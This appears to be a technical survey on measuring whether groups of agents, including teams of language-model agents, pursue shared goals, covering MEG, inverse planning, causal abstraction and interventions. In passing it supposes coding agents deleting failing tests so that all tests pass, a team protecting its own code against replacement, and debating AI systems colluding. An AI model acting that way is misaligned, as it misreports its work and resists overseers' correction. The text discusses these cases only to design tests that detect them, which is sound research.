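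*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with it holding beliefs about hidden facts, updating them properly and acting optimally on them. This test doesn't compare predictions or judge a system by one stretch of behaviour. However, the observer needs a model of the system's inner workings, and an agent that makes mistakes would fail because its actions aren't optimal.

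### Two robots and a lamp

Orseau and colleagues didn't consider groups, so the figures in this example are new calculations from their formulas. In each of ten rounds, a lamp lights up the left or right side, and two robots, A and B, each move left or right. The left side is lit in five rounds and the right side in the other five. If the pair is one joint agent, it picks both moves together and has one of four equally likely goals: send both robots to the lit side, send both to the dark side, make them meet, or keep them apart. If they are two separate agents, each wants either the lit side or the dark side. If the pair is a device, it follows a table that gives the probability of each combination of moves for each lit side. All the hypotheses start with equal probability.

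In Case 1, both robots go to the lit side in every round except one, in which the lamp is on the right and B goes the wrong way. A joint agent that wants both robots on the lit side therefore gets nine rounds right and makes one error, which could have been any of three wrong combinations. The formula gives 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/330. The other three goals add almost nothing, so the average over all four goals is 762 in a million.

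For two separate agents, A's perfect record has a likelihood of 1/11 and B's record of nine out of ten has a likelihood of 1/110, which multiply to 826 in a million. The joint device table gives 1/56 for the rounds with the lamp on the left and 1/280 for the others. Multiplied together, these come to 64 in a million. The probabilities are therefore 46% for one agent, 50% for two and 4% for a device. The robots are clearly better described as agents than as a device, but their behaviour doesn't show whether they are one agent or two.

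Even the evidence for agency depends partly on which alternative the measurer chose. A single table for the pair has to learn the probabilities of four combinations, which lowers its likelihood if the robots are following separate rules. Using one table per robot raises the device likelihood to 154 in a million, and the probability of "joint agent", compared only with "device", falls from 0.92 to 0.83. For ten robots that all follow the lamp perfectly, a joint table would have to cover 1,024 combinations, and ten separate tables would be about 25 billion times as likely to produce the behaviour. A measurer who used only the joint table could make almost any large group look like an agent.

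In Case 2, the robots always end up on the same side, but that is the lit side in only six of the ten rounds (three for each position of the lamp). Neither robot follows the lamp closely, so the likelihood for two separate agents is only 0.187 in a million. The likelihood for one joint agent is 45.9 in a million, 245 times as high.

Half of that 45.9 comes from the possibility that the agent wants to keep the robots apart but fails every time. Such an agent behaves exactly like one that wants them to meet, and the formula includes it by allowing error rates up to 1. MEG includes it too, because it allows negative β. Removing this possibility would only halve the odds, so it has little effect here on the choice between one agent and two. But the measurer can't tell what the agent wants from the likelihood for "one joint agent" without looking at the separate goals.

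The table adds some rivals that a careful measurer would want to rule out.

| Explanation | Likelihood in Case 1 (millionths) | Likelihood in Case 2 (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| One joint agent | 762 | 45.9 |
| Two separate agents | 826 | 0.187 |
| Two agents with the same goal and error rate | 2,381 | 0.378 |
| Two agents, and B may want to join or avoid A | 826 | 19.8 |
| One device table for the pair | 64 | 3.19 |
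| One device table for each robot | 154 | 0.077 |
| Random moves | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two robots built to the same design would probably share a goal and an error rate while still acting separately. In Case 1 this is the best explanation, about three times as likely as one joint agent. Allowing for a shared design matters much more in larger groups. Suppose ten robots follow the lamp perfectly for ten rounds. If the measurer treats their goals and error rates as unrelated, it seems very unlikely that all ten would be reliable lamp-followers, and the odds favor one joint agent by about 590 million to one. If the separate robots share a design, the odds fall to 2.3 to one. Nothing in the record shows that the robots coordinate, and the higher odds came from ignoring the possibility that they are copies.

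This mistake would be easy to make with language-model agents, because they are often copies of one another. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) warn in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* that agents may produce similar outputs because they share training data, prompts or an environment, even if they have no influence on one another. They instead measure how much each agent's internal state reveals about every other's, then divide the agents where those links are weakest. In their tests with simple learning agents, the method correctly rejected cases where behaviour was coordinated but the internal states were not linked. But they acknowledge that shared prompts and other common inputs can also link internal states.

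A shared design doesn't explain Case 2, where one joint agent is still 121 times as likely. A better alternative explanation is that B sees where A goes and follows. If B's possible goals include joining A and avoiding A, as well as the two sides, the likelihood of two separate agents rises from 0.187 to 19.8 in a million, and the odds for one joint agent fall from 245 to 2.3. Blocking B's way could distinguish these explanations. A joint agent that wants a meeting would bring A to B, while a separate A that doesn't care about B would carry on as before.

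Case 2 also shows how the Bayesian comparison differs from MEG. Under the pooled model, the pair's MEG for meeting is 0.693 nats per round, or 6.93 in total, which corresponds to odds of 1,024 to one against random moves. The Bayesian odds are only 48 to one, because the observer didn't know the goal or the error rate in advance. The Bayesian result also depends on prior beliefs. An observer who initially thought one joint agent was 1,000 times less plausible than two separate agents, and who didn't consider that B might follow A, would still think two agents about four times as likely after Case 2.

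### Inferring who is on a team

Cognitive scientists have studied a closely related problem, how people watching a group can tell who is working with whom. Their main tool is *inverse planning*, in which the observer imagines how an agent with a given goal would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's actions. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) applied inverse planning to the structure of teams.

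The model combines two kinds of planning. In *joint planning*, each member of a team acts as its part of an imaginary "team-agent" that controls everyone on the team and maximises their total reward. This is the pooled model with a known utility function. In *best response*, an agent maximises its own reward and treats the others' behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. For example, one agent can best-respond to a team of two others. Each arrangement assigns a probability to every action, with better actions more likely, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each arrangement from the observed actions.

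Shum and colleagues tested the model on a hunting game in which three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag is worth 20 points to share, but it runs away from nearby hunters, and at least two hunters have to enter its square at the same moment to catch it. In nine scenes, 37 people watched the hunters move and rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. They gave ratings at three points in each scene, before anyone had caught anything.

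The model's estimates closely matched people's average ratings, whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or none were. A single move was often enough to show who was working together. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another toward a stag but then turned back for a hare, and both the people's ratings and the model's estimates changed. The match was better when the model averaged over all possible arrangements than when it used only the most likely one. In a second experiment, people predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions correlated with people's at above 0.7, while a version without joint planning did worse.

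These results show that people's judgements about teams resemble a Bayesian comparison between joint and separate planning, but not that the judgements are right. The comparison also left out devices, which could matter because hunters on a team had to converge on the same square. Shum and colleagues recognise that a simple rule of thumb based on who is moving closer to whom may work in scenes like these, and they propose future tests in which it would fail.

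The method also needs much more computation for larger groups. Three hunters can be divided into teams in five ways, but ten can be divided in 115,975, and the observer has to work out a plan for each team. Shum and colleagues suggest using visible signs of team membership to narrow down the possibilities, but warn that this could introduce bias. For AI agents, a log of who sends messages to whom could serve the same purpose.

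The agents in a group may also act jointly on one task and separately on the next. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied agents that prepare meals together in a simulated kitchen without communicating. Each agent uses inverse planning to estimate who is working on which subtask of the recipe, allowing for several agents on the same one. When an agent believes it shares a subtask, it works out how a central planner would direct everyone involved, then carries out its own part of that plan.

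With two agents, the teams needed 35 steps on average to finish a recipe. Teams whose members assumed that nobody shares a subtask needed 72, largely because they couldn't coordinate on passing food across a counter. In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes and judged what each agent was doing, and the inference method matched their judgements better than the four alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried. All these agents had the same reward, but much of the time they could be described well as one chopping the tomato and another chopping the lettuce. Someone who measures only a short stretch of behaviour may therefore find several separate agents in a group that has a single overall goal.

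Other studies assume that the group is one agent and infer only its goal. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, modelled a human and a robot assistant as a single mind trying to collect one of four gems. The human could give the robot an instruction, such as asking it to unlock a door. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is peculiar for a single mind to send itself instructions, and the pooled model has the same difficulty with messages. They solved it by adding a language model that estimates how likely each instruction would be under a given joint plan.

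Before the team had moved, the model gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25, no better than chance, without it. By the end of each scene, the averages were 0.99 with the instruction and 0.98 without. This suggests that, when scoring a group of AI agents, messages help most if the record of actions is short. The model's estimates correlated with those of 120 people at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The model was easily misled, though. Ying and colleagues noticed that its conclusions could change if the human just stood still for a few extra steps.

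*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) also treats two people as one planner, called a "we-agent". In its stories, for example, two people share a burrito, and an observer infers how much they wanted it or how close they are. The planner weighs the food against physical effort and the discomfort of intimacy, which is smaller for close friends than for colleagues. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with people's judgements.

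The almost perfect correlation does not show that the pair is one agent, because the questions in the experiments were about the pair ("their relationship") and a model of the pair was bound to suit them. Chen and colleagues note that their model leaves out how two people come to share an understanding, and that modelling each person's beliefs separately may be important when one of them acts reluctantly or without consent. The same limitation would apply to a group of AI agents in which one member is merely complying with the others. Treating the group as a single planner could predict its behaviour very well and still hide that member's disagreement.

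### Learning a separate reward for each member

Inverse planning usually starts from a short list of goals. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the technique that MEG adapts, can instead learn a reward function from recorded behaviour. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extends it to several agents, each with its own reward function. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) develops another version for agents that keep reacting to one another.

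Each agent's decision rule depends on the others', so Yu and colleagues imagine the agents taking turns revising their actions. On its turn, an agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its reward), given what the others are currently doing, where λ plays the same role as β. After many rounds, the probabilities of the different combinations of actions settle down, and the model uses these as its prediction.

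If all the agents have the same reward, the settled probability of each combination in a one-off decision is proportional to exp(λ × the shared reward), which is exactly the Boltzmann policy of one joint agent in the pooled model. Two robots that each want to meet, and that adjust to each other in this way, behave identically to one agent that wants them to meet, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish the two hypotheses. The joint agent won easily in Case 2 only because the rival agents at first cared about nothing but the lamp.

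Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that had learned three tasks. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks between them. In another, a speaker had to guide a listener to the right landmark, and in the third, one agent tried to reach a target while an opponent tried to stop it. They gave the algorithm 200 recorded runs of each task without indicating whether the agents were cooperating or competing. In the cooperative tasks, the reward functions it learned for the agents were still highly correlated with one another. In the competitive task, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method.

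A measurer could use this approach to look for a shared goal without having to guess it, by learning a reward for each member and checking whether the rewards agree. Agreement would be easier to interpret than disagreement, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Yu and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by assuming a particular form for the learned function, but two members with the same goal could still have learned rewards that look different.

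## Testing the group's supposed goal by intervention

Suppose a mouse lives in a grid where the cheese is always on the left, and it always goes left. It scores the full 0.693 nats for cheese, but it would score the same if it only wanted to be on the left, or if it went left out of habit and had no goal. A longer record won't help, because all three explanations predict the same moves. If we move the cheese to the right, a mouse that wants cheese will start going right once it notices, while the other two will keep going left.

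Two agents who always turn their keys the same way may want to open the lock, or they may just have matching habits. If someone rebuilds the lock so that it opens only when the keys turn in opposite directions, a pair that wants it open has to change what it does. Similarly, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that a collective pattern in a simulated society of language-model agents doesn't identify the rule that produced it, and relies on the measured effects of interventions instead.

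MEG uses only the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of their measure compared with *Discovering Agents*, which includes interventions in its definition of an agent.

### Agents as systems that adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

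The main example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. The mouse should switch to left if the cheese is usually on the left instead, or if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. If both change, it should still choose right.

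To describe such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is the probability of slipping, and the one for its move is its decision rule. Changing the ice for good changes a mechanism, and the mouse's decision rule may change too if it is allowed to practise. Picking up the mouse once and putting it down on the left changes only its position that time, so it has no chance to adapt.

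Two further experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. The first makes the mouse's moves have no effect. If its decision rule still changes with the ice, it isn't adapting to the consequences of its moves, and it doesn't count as an agent on that evidence. The second makes the cheese equally easy to get from either side, then changes the ice. Unlike MEG, this experiment can distinguish a mouse that wants only cheese, which will ignore the change, from one that likes being on the right, which will still adjust.

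An algorithm based on these experiments changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, records which decision rules respond, and infers which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses a best response. The result also depends on which variables the measurer includes. If the true goal is missing, the algorithm labels the nearest recorded causes of that goal as the goal.

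The method can detect influence that nobody intended. Some researchers have proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks, so that it has no incentive to shift the user's opinions. But if engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to what they see would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

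Whether a system adapts can depend on whether the measurer includes the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about a trained program whose policy no longer changes. A team of such programs might fail the test on its own but pass when considered together with the company that keeps retraining it.

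The algorithm can't distinguish a team whose members share a goal from a single agent. Kenton and colleagues tried it on an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer from the human's actions. Because the robot and the human have the same utility function, the algorithm wrongly assigned all their decisions to one agent.

### Objections to the definition

MacDermott worked on *Discovering Agents*, but he and his colleagues criticise it in a later paper. They object that nothing in it determines which variables are mechanisms. The mouse that sees its cheese can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that has them, even though the causal model is essentially the same. They also object that the algorithm looks for utilities among the variables in the world, when a utility is better seen as a hypothesis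 about the agent. Finally, the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer where MEG gives a degree, and they regard it as theoretical rather than practical.

The first objection is the most serious for groups. Ryan Carey made a related point in a comment on Kenton's online summary of *Discovering Agents*, writing that the idea works well when the variables divide neatly into mechanisms and ordinary variables. Often they don't divide so neatly. If the cheese moves between trials and the mouse can see it, its position is an ordinary variable, and the mouse can adapt by following one rule, "go to the cheese", without changing its policy. If the cheese stays put for a month and then moves, its position looks more like a mechanism, and a mouse that has learned to go left must change its policy to adapt.

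### When several agents can count as one

In work presented at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2026, Jørgensen and colleagues combine mechanism variables with causal abstraction. They start with a detailed model of the members and ask whether a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, would give the same answers.

They first define an agent relative to a standard of rationality. Given a utility function, a *rationality relation* lists the decision rules that would be rational in each set of circumstances. Their main standard is best response, so the list contains every rule that maximises expected utility given the rest of the world, including what other agents do. Something is an agent with that utility function if the rule it follows is on the list in all possible circumstances, including ones that haven't occurred.

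By this definition everything is an agent, because any behaviour is a best response under a utility function that ranks all outcomes equal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behaviour, given the same information, must differ between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the rock but not a weathervane, which responds to changes in the wind and whose responses are all still best responses under that utility function. Kenton and colleagues' experiment of cutting off a system's effects would exclude the weathervane.

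The next step is to translate between the two models. The measurer decides which members' variables make up each group variable, how the members' actions translate into a group action, and how a change in the members' circumstances translates into a change in the group's. The measurer can then predict the effect of a change either by working out how each member responds and translating the result into group terms, or by translating the change first and working out how a single agent would respond. The single-agent model is a valid *causal abstraction* if both methods give the same probabilities for every change the translation covers, including no change at all. If the members could settle into more than one equilibrium, the single-agent model has to reproduce all the possibilities and add no others.

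The abstraction is *strong* if every change one can describe at the group level corresponds to a change one could make to the members or their surroundings. Otherwise, the group model could include claims that no experiment on the real group could test.

MEG measures how well a goal predicts what a group did, while causal abstraction tests whether the goal predicts what the group would do after each of many changes. In its exact form, causal abstraction requires every prediction to be correct.

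### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an actor-critic pair can validly be described as one agent maximising the real reward, even though the actor follows only the critic's predictions.

A small example with made-up numbers shows why. The actor chooses between actions A and B. A leads to a sunny state with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.7; otherwise the state is cloudy. A sunny state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and a cloudy state with probability 0.1. The expected reward is therefore 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B. An accurate critic outputs these values, so the actor picks B.

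Now someone swaps the rewards, so that the cloudy state gives a reward 90% of the time. The critic revises its figures to 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward and knew how the world worked would have made the same two choices. The proof shows that this holds for any probabilities.

If someone swaps the rewards but freezes the critic's figures, the actor keeps choosing B because it responds only to those figures. The critic detects the swap but takes no action. Only the pair adjusts its actions when the source of reward changes, so the goal of obtaining real reward belongs to the pair in a fairly strict sense.

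The result matters for safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had questioned this kind of analysis because one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as its only agent. That diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent diagram as an alternative, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is valid.

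The proof covers only a single decision, with a critic that is always accurate and an actor that always follows its advice. A real critic takes time to learn, so after a swap the pair would pursue the old reward for a while. The pair also counts as one agent only with respect to changes in the outside world. The one-agent model correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the rewards, but it has no variable for the critic, so it can't describe what happens when someone tampers with the critic's figures. Such tampering would make the pair stop maximising reward.

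### A shared payoff is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues show that agents with exactly the same goal may not count as one agent. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent making both choices would pick 1 and 1. But two agents that each choose a best response to the other can also get stuck at 0 and 0, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The detailed model has two equilibria and the one-agent model has one, so the one-agent model isn't a valid abstraction.

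MEG gives a striking result for a pair that is stuck. With its partner's choice fixed at 0, each agent is making its only optimal choice and scores the full 0.693 for the shared payoff. But under the pooled model, the pair scores only 0.04 out of a possible 1.386, since a payoff of 1 is barely better than the 0.75 that random choices would earn on average. Both members are perfectly goal-directed, they have the same goal, and the group hardly appears to pursue it. (These are new calculations from MEG's formula.)

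A pair that has settled on 1 and 1 scores 1.386, the same as a single agent. A measurer could tell the two cases apart by raising the payoff for 0 and 0 from 1 to 3. A single agent would move to the better outcome, but two best-responding agents could stay at 1 and 1, since neither gains by moving alone.

The agents can solve this problem by using *first-mover rationality*, in which each agent chooses as if the others will see its choice and respond to it. Each agent expects a payoff of 2 if it chooses 1, because its partner would follow, and a payoff of 1 if it chooses 0. Both therefore choose 1, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair is then a strong abstraction into one agent. The agents need correct beliefs about who else is an agent and what the others want. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such alternative ways of reasoning may be especially relevant to AI agents, which may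 interact with copies of themselves or be able to read each other's parameters.

Whether a group is one agent therefore depends on its members' goals and on how they reason about each other. Replacing one model with another that has the same goal but reasons differently could create a collective agent or break one up.

### Members whose rules never change

Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 gives one set of conditions under which we can rule out a group agent by inspecting the members. Suppose that the members' decision rules stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, that the group-level model is a strong abstraction, and that it keeps all the information on which the members act. Then the group is at most a trivial agent.

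The proof compares any two sets of circumstances at the group level. Because the abstraction is strong, someone could bring about each set by changing something around the members. The members' rules don't change, so for any given information they take each combination of actions with the same probability in both cases. The group's rule is a translation of the members' rules, so it must also be the same in both cases.

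The condition about information prevents a group from seeming to adapt when it hasn't. Suppose every member turns left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a green one. When half the lights are red, the group turns left half the time. If someone makes 90% of them red, the group turns left 90% of the time. Under a group-level model that records only that a light came on, the group's policy seems to have changed. Under a model that also records the colour, the policy is the same in both cases.

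Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help assure us that AI systems debating each other are not colluding. Proposition 16 gives weaker assurance than it first appears to, though, because of the trouble with dividing mechanisms from information. If a team of language models has fixed parameters, and the model of the group treats everything the agents read as information, then each agent's rule is a fixed function from text to action, and the proposition implies that the team is not a non-trivial agent. The proposition would be correct, but the team could still read about a change in the world and respond with a coordinated plan, so it could be just as dangerous as before.

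This suggests that the result can rule out a group agent that adapts in ways its members' fixed rules don't already provide for. Finding out whether those rules already contain purposeful responses requires varying the information and observing what the group does.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their approach in a simulation where exact abstraction isn't always possible. It contained 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

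a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first term is the benefit of polluting at home, the second makes further pollution less and less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the world's total. The interventions reduced a for some or all citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. After each one, the votes settled into an equilibrium.

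They wanted to know whether five agents could replace the thousand citizens. Each country received a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, which means that its pollution at equilibrium would be

q = α/2 − δ × Q

Here α measures how much the country wants to pollute, and δ measures how much it cuts back for each extra unit of pollution in the world.

To estimate δ for a country, Jørgensen and colleagues intervened ten times, normally changing only the preferences of people in other countries, and measured how the country responded. They then built a neural network to convert an intervention on the thousand citizens into a value of α for each country. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on another 500. As a baseline, they always predicted the average outcome without intervention.

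The countries used three voting systems. In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments give citizens an incentive to report honestly. In median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. In random dictator voting, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

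| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the five-agent model | Five-agent model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. For scale, if every citizen had average preferences, VCG voting without interventions would produce a world total of about 8.3. VCG's error is under 1% of that total, while the error for random dictators is more than half of it.

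Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the five-agent model captures the effects of interventions under VCG and median voting. Their simulation, which they describe as a proof of concept, shows that one can fit such a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the countries are agents.

Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the five-agent model was exact for VCG voting, because the total utility of a country's citizens has the same form as the utility function given to the country. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect training and is not evidence about whether the country is an agent.

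The fit was not guaranteed in this way for median voting, but the test is still easy to pass. The network can output a new α for each country after every intervention, so it can match any definite outcome by setting α to 2 × (q + δ × Q). A low error therefore shows mainly that the network could learn to predict the outcome from the intervention. A country that always emitted 2 units, whatever its citizens wanted, would fit perfectly with α = 4 and δ = 0, although it would be better described as a device.

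A stricter test would let a country's α depend only on its own citizens. The network received the interventions on everybody, so it could change one country's apparent goal when people in another country changed their minds. If France is one agent, a campaign in Germany should affect France's actions only through the level of pollution, without changing France's goal. Median voting might well pass this test, since each citizen's preferred level falls linearly as world pollution rises, but the median citizen can change as it does.

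The poor result for random dictators is also hard to interpret. Once the dictators are drawn, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility function. But the network's only input was the intervention, which doesn't identify the dictator. The simulation also gave each country a single δ, even though dictators differ in δ too. The error therefore combines the randomness of the draw with the lack of a lasting national goal. Giving the model the dictators' identities and letting both α and δ vary would remove the error and show that these countries have a goal on each occasion, but not always the same one.

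### Computing MEG across interventions

The errors in the voting simulation are in units of pollution, and the baseline is "no change". MEG scores are in nats and compare a goal with random choice, so the two can't be converted into each other. But MEG could be computed across interventions. MacDermott and colleagues left this to future work, and no published study appears to have done it for a group. The calculation below follows from their definition, and its figures are new.

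The measurer chooses a set of settings, such as "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right", and gives each setting k a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is

max over β of Σ w × E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s, k) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The outer sum runs over the settings and the inner sum over the group's decisions. The model policy m can depend on the setting, but its utility function and β are the same in all of them. This is equivalent to adding the setting to the causal graph as one more variable that the group can observe, and then computing MEG as usual. MacDermott and colleagues' objection that mechanisms are just variables implies that MEG needs no new theory to include them.

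Keeping the same β across settings is essential. The mouse that always goes left reaches the cheese when it is on the left and misses it when it is on the right. If the measurer scores each setting separately, the mouse gets 0.693 for cheese in both, because MEG allows a negative β and the mouse seems to be avoiding cheese in the second. With one β for both settings, the mouse scores 0, because overall it does no better than chance. A mouse that follows the cheese still scores 0.693.

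The actor-critic example shows the clearest difference between a group and its member. It uses two equally weighted settings, the original rewards and the swapped ones, and the supposed goal is the real reward.

| | Original rewards only | Both settings, one β |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, with the critic's figures frozen | 0.693 | 0 |
| Actor and critic together | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The intervention shows that the actor alone is less directed toward the real reward than the pair is, although the two appear equally directed in the original setting. Both rows count only the choice between A and B, so the pair's higher score doesn't come from making more decisions. The difference does depend on freezing the critic while the measurer scores the actor. If the critic keeps updating its figures, the actor also gets 0.693. A member's score in a single setting depends on what its partner does in the same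 way.

Suppose the two agents with keys adapt only partially, always opening the original lock but opening the rebuilt one 80% of the time. Under the pooled model, the pair scores 0.37 for opening the lock, compared with 0.69 for perfect success. That score is the average of 0.59 on the original lock and 0.15 on the rebuilt one. A pair that kept turning its keys the same way out of habit would score 0. Reporting the score for each setting as well as the average makes it easier to see where a supposed goal stops predicting well.

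If the utility function is unknown, the measurer should choose both it and β using some of the settings, then calculate the score in others without adjusting either. This guards against the problem in the voting simulation, where the goal could change after every intervention. It also makes the test harder to pass, because predictions based on a goal that fits only the first settings can be worse than chance in the new ones, which gives a negative score.

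The choice of weights and the size of the stakes can still distort the result. A measurer who gives 99% of the weight to familiar conditions will get almost the same score as before. If the measurer uses one β for all settings, a model agent chooses much more sharply where the payoffs are ten times larger, so a real group that is equally careful in both settings will fit the model poorly.

### Choosing changes that the group can notice

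Many interventions would be useless because the competing goals would still lead to the same behaviour as each other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a *proxy goal*, which matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. It divides settings into those that distinguish the two goals and those that don't. The risk of learning a proxy goal is greatest when almost no training settings distinguish the goals but almost all settings in use do. Someone who tests a group in settings picked at random from the training conditions may therefore learn little. If only 1% of those settings distinguish the goals, there is a 37% chance that a hundred random picks will include none of them.

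It is better to write down the rival explanations first and then look for an intervention for which they predict different behavior. For example, if a team of coding agents seems to be protecting its own code, one could offer it a replacement that does the assigned job better. The team would accept the replacement if its goal is to do the job, but not if its goal is to keep its code. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* also recommends checking that an effect persists with different models and differently worded prompts, and that the agents' recorded actions occurred in the order the explanation requires.

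Researchers can also intervene on the links between members. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studies how individually harmless messages can together lead an agent to support a prohibited action. The method removes messages to find which are necessary for that support, and keeps only selected messages to find which are sufficient. It then replays the agents' behaviour without certain messages to check whether the action stops. The paper uses this experiment to explain an action and doesn't measure a goal, but the same experiment would help measure one. If agents still act alike after their messages are cut, they may just be copies with the same habits. A shared goal becomes a better explanation if they stop and then find another way to reach the same result.

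The group also needs time to adapt. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring a decision rule only after learning has settled. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that groups of learning agents sometimes cycle without ever settling, which their equilibrium models don't represent. Someone measuring such a group might find at one moment that it has adapted and a little later that it hasn't.

Failure to adapt may also mean that the group didn't notice the change. An agent whose goal is cheese will still go left if it hasn't noticed that the cheese is no longer there. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests how well language-model agents explore environments that change. Agents gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3% of the relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%.

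One way to check is to examine the model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* altered a single agent's environment in controlled ways and decoded from this activity where the agent believed it and its goal were. The measurer can then judge the agent's moves against those beliefs rather than the true layout. For a group, the measurer would have to do this for each member, since one agent may have noticed the change and not told the others. The pooled model would count the others' mistakes against the supposed goal, so the separate-information model is fairer for scoring a group soon after an intervention.

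## Scoring teams of language-model agents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a goal-directedness score for a team of language-model agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) comes closest, using information theory to test whether a team works as an integrated unit or as a loose collection of individuals. But it measures synergy, which is about how the parts relate to the whole, and a team could have plenty of synergy without pursuing any particular goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining two existing methods for single language models with their own test for collective agents, but didn't try it. Anyone who wants a team score therefore has to build one from the methods for single models.

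### Text as an action

MacDermott and colleagues advise keeping a system's own actions out of the target. This matters even more for a language model, which can write almost anything, than for a mouse in a grid, which has only a few moves. For a team of coding agents, the target could be how many tests the program passes or how much computing budget the team holds. Messages in which the agents announce a common purpose can't be the target, because they are actions too.

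Even when the target is a state of the world, it can be too easy to reach in unintended ways. If the agents can edit the tests, a team can make "all tests pass" true by repairing the program or by deleting the failing tests. An evaluator can tell which it did by also running a hidden set of tests.

A baseline of random text can also inflate an agent's score by crediting it for writing readable English. Suppose a reviewer has to approve good code and reject bad code, and one random string in a million is a readable verdict, with approvals and rejections equally likely. By MEG's formula, a reviewer who is always right scores 14.5 nats, of which only 0.69 comes from choosing the right verdict and 13.8 from writing a readable one. The measurer should therefore record the decision as "approve" or "reject" and compare it with a coin flip between the two. Someone has to sort the text into these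 categories, preferably by rules written in advance.

### How much of its ability a model uses

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues handle text in this way. Their models give commands such as "measure block a" in a simulated world of blocks, and the random baseline picks random blocks instead of random words. The score is

(actual return − random return) / (return at full use of ability − random return)

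where the return is the total reward for the task.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, so it helps to measure several times. Everitt and colleagues test how well the model can measure in a separate task, where it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. The average height of the simulated builder's towers is what the model could achieve by using its full ability.

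With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average and the best two make 17.5 cm. If the model's measuring skill would allow 17.2 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. (The 17.2 and 16.5 are made up for illustration.)

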